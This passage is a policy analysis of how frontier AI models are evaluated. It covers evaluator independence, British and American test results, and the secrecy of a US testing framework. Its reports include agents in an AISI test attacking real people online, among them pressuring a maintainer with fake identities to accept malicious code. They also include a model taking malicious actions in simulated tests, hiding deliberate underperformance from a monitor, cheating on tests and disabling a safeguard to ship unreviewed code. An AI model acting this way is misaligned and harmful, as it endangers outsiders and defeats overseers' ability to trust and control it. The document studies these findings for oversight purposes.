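Hiring more evaluators makes the public safer only if the developer cannot hide their reports. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing it. If the developer hires three evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that the published report misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. If the developer has to disclose all three reports, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 0.3^3, or less than 3%. These figures assume that the evaluators make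 their mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they use the same tests.

The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to include available outside reports in the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company may have written those obligations itself.

Evaluators who take no money from a developer can also depend on it, because they need its permission to test the next model. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to sustain their work over time.

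They applied this definition to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. For each project, they recorded who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Evaluators who designed the work but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the researchers relied on documents, but frontier evaluators are in a similar position. METR, for example, can design a test but cannot run it on an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

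Adan and colleagues also examined what ten government institutes did in three international testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. Being part of a government therefore does not make a tester independent if someone else controls the means of testing.

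### Public money, accreditation and legal protection

Public funding removes the evaluator's need to please a paying client. In their study, Adan and colleagues counted philanthropic grants as resources under the evaluator's control because the funder could not withdraw them during the funded period. They gave only partial credit for free computing from a provider. By that reasoning, a three-year EU contract gives an evaluator more security than a developer's offer of free access, although a government can also decline to renew a contract after an unwelcome report.

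Evaluators could at least disclose when developers pay them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a "Financial Incentive Statement" for companies that rank models using private test questions. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the financial incentive. The paper also suggests borrowing the internal barriers that financial firms use to keep one division's interests from influencing another.

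Accreditation would let a public body set minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. It could base these on AEF-1, a standard that calls for evaluators to have enough access, computing power and time, and the freedom to decide the scope, methods and presentation of results. The body could then refuse to recognise a three-day test of a model's biological knowledge, no matter how good the evaluator was.

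But accreditation alone does not stop a company from looking for the most lenient accredited firm. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, so the developer still chooses its auditor. A state could instead assign an evaluator from an accredited list and bill the developer. The evaluator would then have little reason to please a particular company, though the state would have to prevent favouritism when assigning evaluators.

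*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that legislators require companies to share the information evaluators need, and that they let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Otherwise, a developer could withhold records that might reveal a flaw and still pass because the evaluator found nothing wrong.

Legal protection matters most to researchers the developer did not invite. They risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats when they probe a model. Some have called for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish good-faith research.

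After a model's release, the Code requires companies that sign it to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe or safer. The companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or for publishing findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

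A six-week delay is tolerable if it gives a company time to fix a security hole. But this protection does not cover tests before release, when a warning would be most useful. The company also selects the evaluators, although it must publish its criteria.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, some developers offered outsiders much closer access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

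In their study of these assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would make it harder for the host company to control the result. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the missing material affected their conclusions. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, in time, could also take them to a government if other measures failed.

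These terms are stronger than those of the first trials, but a company that agreed to them voluntarily could later withdraw. The study cites on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents. In the United States, those inspectors are government officials with legal powers. The precedents are therefore good evidence that a company can operate with outsiders on site, but weaker evidence that invited evaluators can hold it to account.

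### The Federation's proposal for the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it. The paper argues that nobody outside the agency has the role or the information to catch an error.

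The NSA's director must consult other officials, but all of them work inside the government. If the classified benchmark overlooked an important kind of hacking, the agency might clear a dangerous model and never learn what the benchmark had missed.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Contractors such as universities and nonprofits run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 such centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and two centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

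These centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, so their staff could work with a benchmark that METR could not see. The centres do not rely on developers for money because their agreements restrict outside work. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use.

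It also recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what the organisations do. Publishing the criteria would make it harder for officials to favour particular businesses, and would not require the government to reveal anything about the benchmark.

The proposal would give the NSA a competent second opinion and largely solve the problem of evaluators who depend on developers. It would do less to reduce evaluators' dependence on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with the centres the Federation names. A centre that regularly contradicted the NSA might fear losing its next contract. The government could reduce that risk by letting another department appoint the assessors, or by requiring the NSA to explain in writing to congressional committees why it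 had rejected an assessor's finding.

The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, buildings and staff. The delay would depend on when a centre started its assessment. If the assessment took two weeks and the 30-day government window opened only afterwards, the process would last 44 days, almost half the 90 days that the draft order of May would have allowed. If the centre began while the developer was still working on the model, it might add no delay.

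## What government tests have found and what they can miss

Most of the detailed results governments have published on frontier models come from Britain's AISI. In its May 2026 count of CAISI's evaluations, NIST named none of the models and gave no scores. The European Commission has not yet announced an evaluation of its own.

Published results show what testers found, but outsiders often can't tell whether anyone acted on it. Developers also run their own tests, so a company that adds a safeguard after a government test may have planned to add it anyway.

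### The first joint tests

By February 2024, AISI had started testing models before their release. That April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research findings, staff and access to models. They then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI published accounts of these tests in November and December 2024.

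In 2025, both institutes also attacked developers' products to find faults the companies could fix. CAISI's specialists worked on ChatGPT Agent in July, and in September AISI described its ongoing work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. A developer can act on such findings more easily than on a score from a test of biological knowledge.

### AISI's results up to December 2025

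AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) brought together two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The testers usually gave each model every task ten times. Models improved quickly in all the areas tested:

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person more than an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
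| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts until early 2024 | Up to 60% above the experts' score |
| Advice on biology experiments that have gone wrong | Below the experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts' score |
| Simplified versions of tasks a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |

The comparisons with experts are relative. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%.

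AISI also measured how much models help people by asking non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet. The difference in success rates is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have. Writing feasible instructions is only one part of successful laboratory work, although AISI found in other studies that novices could complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

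The safeguards were getting stronger, but AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In one comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat a model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. Progress was uneven, as an expert could defeat an open model's safeguards in 20 minutes but needed five hours for a well-defended closed model. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, which suggests that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much work a company puts into them.

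The effects of these tests are hard to trace. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) credits AISI's findings with strengthening safeguards and helping companies decide on releases, but gives no examples. AISI identifies the two models in its safeguards comparison only as Model A and Model B, so outsiders cannot match its findings with later changes to a product. The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is encouraging, and AISI attributes progress of this kind partly to companies' efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks quickly. AISI's own attacks probably contributed, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

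### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI published much more about individual models in 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a two-part test of the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. In the first part, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

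Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of its ability or inability to attack industrial equipment.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against good defences.

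Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public when AISI published these results. AISI may have shared its findings with the company earlier, and they could have influenced the decision or only confirmed what Anthropic already believed.

A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggests that test scores did not determine whether a company restricted its model. GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had pointed to the two models' similar results on a range of cyber benchmarks. Yet OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. The companies may have had good reasons to differ, such as different levels of trust in their safeguards.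 But no British or American rule set a score above which a company had to restrict its model.

Both models were also close to the limit of what AISI's shorter hacking tasks could measure. Six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they cannot show how much more it could do. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences.

### Open models and American tests

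In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. In a separate comparison that summer, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

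This finding means that if a company keeps a dangerous closed model from the public, attackers may be able to download a comparable open one about half a year later. The restriction gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it does not remove the danger permanently.

American officials intervened in the releases of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in June 2026, but neither intervention clearly began with a government test result. It is unclear whether CAISI's tests during GPT-5.6's limited release affected the date of its general launch. The order against Fable 5 followed a discovery by Amazon's researchers.

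### AISI's own incident

A test can itself put outsiders at risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Agents taking a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The 21% may therefore overstate how often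 an agent would go beyond the test without such help.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It created false online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

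AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Unlike OpenAI's models before the Hugging Face break-in, they had not escaped from a closed test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do at their best. Both measures were common practice, but AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online and had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. These mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because some agents with the correct instructions also went beyond the test.

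AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It decided to require a justification each time testers want to give a model such access, to introduce monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began to review past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Three weeks later, it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

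Irregular, a private security company, reported incidents similar to AISI's, according to CyberScoop, and OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That is hard to believe in AISI's case, because AISI had to admit its own mistakes and ask GitHub to help remove what the agents had left behind.

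Tighter controls make tests safer but may make them less realistic. A human attacker can use the whole internet, so a model confined to a small list of websites may seem less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

AISI then developed a test for this kind of behaviour. The model gets a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulate the internet by writing the responses from websites and people, so the tested model cannot harm anyone.

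AISI ran the test on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card when it released Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra carried out malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). These included supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra carried out such actions in two of 500 runs. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge more often than earlier OpenAI models.

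The 12% is hard to interpret for real use because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task. AISI was running further experiments to settle the question. In another test, AISI found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

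OpenAI released Astra despite the 12% result. It began monitoring customers' use of Astra for signs that the model was exceeding its instructions, using a system based on one it already ran internally. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had also concluded from its own investigation that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. It reserved the most sensitive cyber abilities for vetted users. OpenAI may have taken AISI's finding into account, but these measures could all have followed from its own work.

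The finding was still useful to Astra's users. Clearer instructions reduced the behaviour by about 97%, so customers can lower the risk by telling an agent what is off limits. But two failures in 500 runs would be too many for a company running thousands of such agents.

### Too little time

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. AISI ran out of time to test how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour when Astra was working as an agent, which is when it could do the most damage.

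AISI did complete some simpler tests. It found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems that take people 3.6 minutes. Astra followed instructions to write its reasoning in a particular way 93% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Both abilities could help a model avoid a monitor that reads its reasoning. But AISI had not tested whether Astra avoided monitors, and made no claim about how well monitoring worked overall.

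AISI's Trends Report describes an experiment that illustrates what a short test can miss. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one leading model for hacking tasks. The model's success rate rose by almost ten percentage points, though the model itself was unchanged. Testers with only a few days would have reported the lower score and might have mistaken it for the limit of the model's ability.

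### Small computing budgets

A model working on a long task uses tokens as it reads, reasons and tries things out. Testers usually limit how many it can use, partly to control costs. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need to set this limit high to understand what recent models can do.

AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, explains why a low token limit distorts test results. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens a model tends to need. The limit therefore stops the model on the longest and hardest tasks first, and testers may record a failure on a task the model could have completed with more tokens.

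AISI measured the length of hacking tasks, in hours of expert work, that the best models could complete with 80% reliability. The length was about two hours when models could use 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours when they could use 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so testers using a smaller budget might have wrongly concluded that no model could finish it.

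The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released in the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it functions.

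A low test budget is a particular problem when the result affects a release decision. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) links test budgets to release decisions. A customer or attacker may later spend far more on a task than the testers did, and falling prices will make that easier. But running every test with 20 times as many tokens would cost roughly 20 times as much. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

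### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. At the high setting, the figure for GPT-5.5 was 28%. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

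Testers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue them in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these cases, well below Apollo's figures but far above the 0.76% rate in the original work, which several different models had done.

Even a tester's identity can be hard to hide. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite its precautions, an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the timeline of its research.

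A model might also do badly on purpose to seem less dangerous. In 2025, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no reasoning about deliberately underperforming, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This method works only if models write down what they are doing. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but not that it would do so without instructions.

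Models can also get scores that are too high. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability tests. A model that reaches the answer by an unintended shortcut may lack the skill the test was meant to measure. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did as well as count its correct answers, which takes time they often do not have.

### A model that changes after the test

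AISI's first published results on Mythos Preview understated what Anthropic's partners could use. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three. It was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic gave this stronger version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

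Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing "The Last Ones" on each attempt, their number of successes would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what frontier models can do.

A developer can also change what a model can do without retraining it. In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Security Institute listed longer inputs, the sale of fine-tuning access and new tools such as web search as reasons to test a model again. Outsiders may find better ways to use a model after its release. A test before launch therefore needs a record of the exact version tested and the tools it had, and somebody has to decide when a change is large enough to justify another test.

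### Use inside the company

A government test just before launch comes too late to prevent harm that the model causes while the developer's own staff are using it. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times across 54,218 tasks for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra altered a safeguard so that it could put unreviewed code into use. The rate was about one in 1,600 tasks, less than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a company whose staff gave the model 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about six serious problems daily. The monitor may have missed some problems or raised false alarms.

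After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI required new models to pass alignment tests before its staff could use the models widely. These tests check whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet its new safety requirements. These checks happen early enough to reduce the danger, but the company runs them itself.

AISI has begun to examine this stage too. In July 2026, it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. If AISI finds a way past a monitor, the company can fix the monitor before relying on it to supervise a more capable model.

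## Whether the rules and results should be public

AISI published its scores for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so outsiders can compare the two models' hacking skills. CAISI has published results for only some of the models it has tested, and the White House has kept the rules of its testing framework from the public.

A government can publish or withhold the rules of a testing scheme, the threshold at which they apply to a model, the test results, and the names of the organisations that receive a model early. A good reason for withholding one of these may not apply to the others.

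### The case for secrecy

Published details can help attackers. If testers described exactly how they got past a model's safeguards, anyone could repeat the attack until the developer fixed those safeguards. Even a bare score may help a criminal decide which model is worth stealing, and foreign spies would learn from a list of early recipients where to look for the model.

Publicity can also spoil a test, because published questions may contaminate the next model's training data.

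Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. A developer that gives officials access to an unreleased model reveals what it will be selling in a few months, and its customer list would interest competitors. If officials could publish whatever they found, a company might share less with them. This matters most to CAISI and AISI, which cannot compel companies to cooperate.

Defenders of the White House's decision to withhold the framework cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The second reason is weak because governments often publish rules they expect to change, as the Commerce Department did with its proposed reporting rule in 2024.

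### The case for publicity

A company cannot contest a rule that it has never read. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in its lawsuit over the framework, argues that Congress likewise cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review a decision they cannot identify.

Secret rules also leave room for favouritism. Suppose officials give one bank access to a powerful model weeks before its competitor. The first bank can find and repair flaws in its software sooner. Officials may have a good reason, for instance that the first bank runs an important payment system. But if they publish no criteria, the competitor cannot tell whether that was the reason or the first bank had friends in the administration.

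Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the approvals of June 2026 as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy accuses the Trump administration of using its regulatory power to pit companies against one another. The group has not shown that anyone received a model early as a favour, but secrecy would hide any evidence of this.

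Secrecy also hinders safety researchers. On 26 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on it, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Other developers could learn from both, but Protect Democracy points out that the people working on such failures cannot find out whether the government's framework tests for them.

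### How secrecy favours established firms

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia are among the companies that can see the framework, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. These companies can have the required secure storage and access logs ready when they offer officials a model, while a newcomer that first learns of the requirements when it contacts the government may have to postpone its launch.

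Companies that see the rules early can also influence them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. Small developers that have not read a requirement cannot object that it would cost them the most. Fortune reported a broader concern that a few dominant firms increasingly shape American AI regulation in conversations with officials.

Publishing the framework would only partly solve this problem, because large companies also have more lawyers to deal with published rules. Many small developers would not have to submit their models anyway, since the framework covers only state-of-the-art ones. Secrecy probably does the most harm to a company about to build its first such model.

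### The framework and the lawsuit

When the White House announced the finished framework on 3 August, an official told reporters that it was unclassified but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff met companies to go over the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details.

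Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the White House's decision not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

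On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sent requests to the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text, the names of participants and the legal basis, but not the classified thresholds.

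The cyber director's office replied that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not respond in time to a request for faster handling. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September and asked the court to speed up the process. The group argued that the records would be out of date within weeks because officials apply the framework again to each new model.

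More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

By then, Protect Democracy had reached an agreement with the government, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, it had narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for information on software flaws.

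The government answered on 30 October with a letter and an index of the records it had found, which Protect Democracy posted online. It withheld all 30 records, a total of 60 pages, and maintained that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the contents of the index:

| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
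|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security, and the letter warned of "grave damage" from disclosure. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 covers legal advice, internal deliberations and presidential communications. The index contains no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

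Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or the government classified the framework later. The protection for internal deliberations applies more clearly to a draft order than to a finished framework, although the protection for presidential communications can also cover finished documents. The government can keep the framework secret if any one of its three exemptions succeeds.

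The government identified the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Governments normally protect legal advice, but here that leaves the public without any statement of which law the government relies on. Officials need little legal authority to ask a company for a favour, but much more if the company cannot safely refuse.

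Officials sent the first message about trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were clearing early recipients before they had finished the rules. Bot Mutiny also reports that the government said it withheld the messages because the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. A hospital or water company that is not already a customer of a leading developer may therefore have little chance of early access.

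Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. A judge can read the documents in private and order the government to release parts of them. Courts usually give officials considerable leeway on national security, but the government still has to justify each line it withholds from a document it has shown to several companies.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

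Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration on 30 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter, he argued that open findings help other researchers and said that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The point about Chinese products should carry some weight with the administration, which justifies much of its AI policy by competition with China.

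CAISI published at least one assessment after the reported order, its joint study of Kimi K3 with AISI in July. But by 8 November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same story, calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and reports that its staff now answer informally to a White House office.

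CAISI published results on Kimi K3 but withheld those on American models. The reason could be innocent. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so CAISI did not need an agreement with its developer. But if a government publishes the weaknesses of foreign models and nothing about domestic ones, buyers may conclude that the domestic ones are safer. They cannot tell whether those models passed, failed or were never tested.

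### What Britain and the EU publish

AISI publishes its Inspect software, scores for some named models and an outline of its methods. It has also published a detailed account of its own security incident. It gives developers the specific attacks that worked and keeps some sensitive methods to itself. Other results first appear in a developer's system card, as AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra did, so the developer decides how to present them.

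Ministers are less open than the testers. They will not confirm which companies gave AISI a model before launch. AISI's advice to ministers can also stay private, and the directors' letter of 29 November became public only because the prime minister's office published it. The British public therefore knows more about the test results than about the terms on which AISI gets the models.

In the EU, anyone can read the AI Act, the Code of Practice and the detailed rules for evaluations. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. But companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence.

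Companies that sign the Code publish a summary of a Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They do not need to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model. They can leave out of the summary anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The company writes the summary, and only the AI Office can compare it with the full report.

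| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Order public, framework withheld | Methods public in outline, few details of access terms | Public |
| Threshold | Classified | No binding threshold | Public compute threshold |
| Results | CAISI's public reports stopped | Scores for some named models | Full reports confidential, some summaries public |
| Early recipients | Withheld | No government list | No government list |

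### Which secrets are worth keeping

The arguments for secrecy hardly apply to the rules. The executive order already made public the 30-day window, the existence of a classified benchmark and the agencies in charge. Knowing how a company can question a decision doesn't help a hacker, and a government's procedure is not a company's trade secret. If a few lines of the framework describe how officials guard a model, the government could redact them.

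Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could still describe the general level of skill that makes a model "covered", such as being able to take over a small company's network without help. A driving theory test can similarly have a public pass mark and secret questions. Developers could then better judge whether their next model was likely to be covered. They might try to keep it just below the threshold, but that would be difficult without seeing the questions.

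For results, the amount of detail and the timing matter most. Testers should share a working attack only with the developer until it has fixed the flaw. Publishing a general score carries less risk. AISI, which works with Britain's cyber security authorities, evidently considers that risk acceptable even for models as capable as Mythos Preview. Officials could protect a company's launch plans by waiting until launch day to publish the score.

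Whether to publish the names of early recipients is the hardest choice, because publishing them creates a security risk and withholding them leaves room for favouritism. A small utility known to have a powerful unreleased model would be an attractive target for thieves. The government could publish its selection criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends, and the number of recipients in each industry. It could give the names to congressional committees in confidence.

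The government could also release the names of companies that had early access once the model is on general sale. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, before the government answered Protect Democracy, so by then a list of the companies that had the model in June would have been of little use to a thief. Developers might still object to revealing their customers to competitors.

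## Which government sees a model first

Foreign governments also want early access to new models, but American companies develop most of the leading closed models and keep them on servers they control. British or European officials can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees and the US government does not object. For two years American officials encouraged companies to share their models with Britain. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two companies to hold new models back until American agencies had tested them.

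### Cooperation before the break

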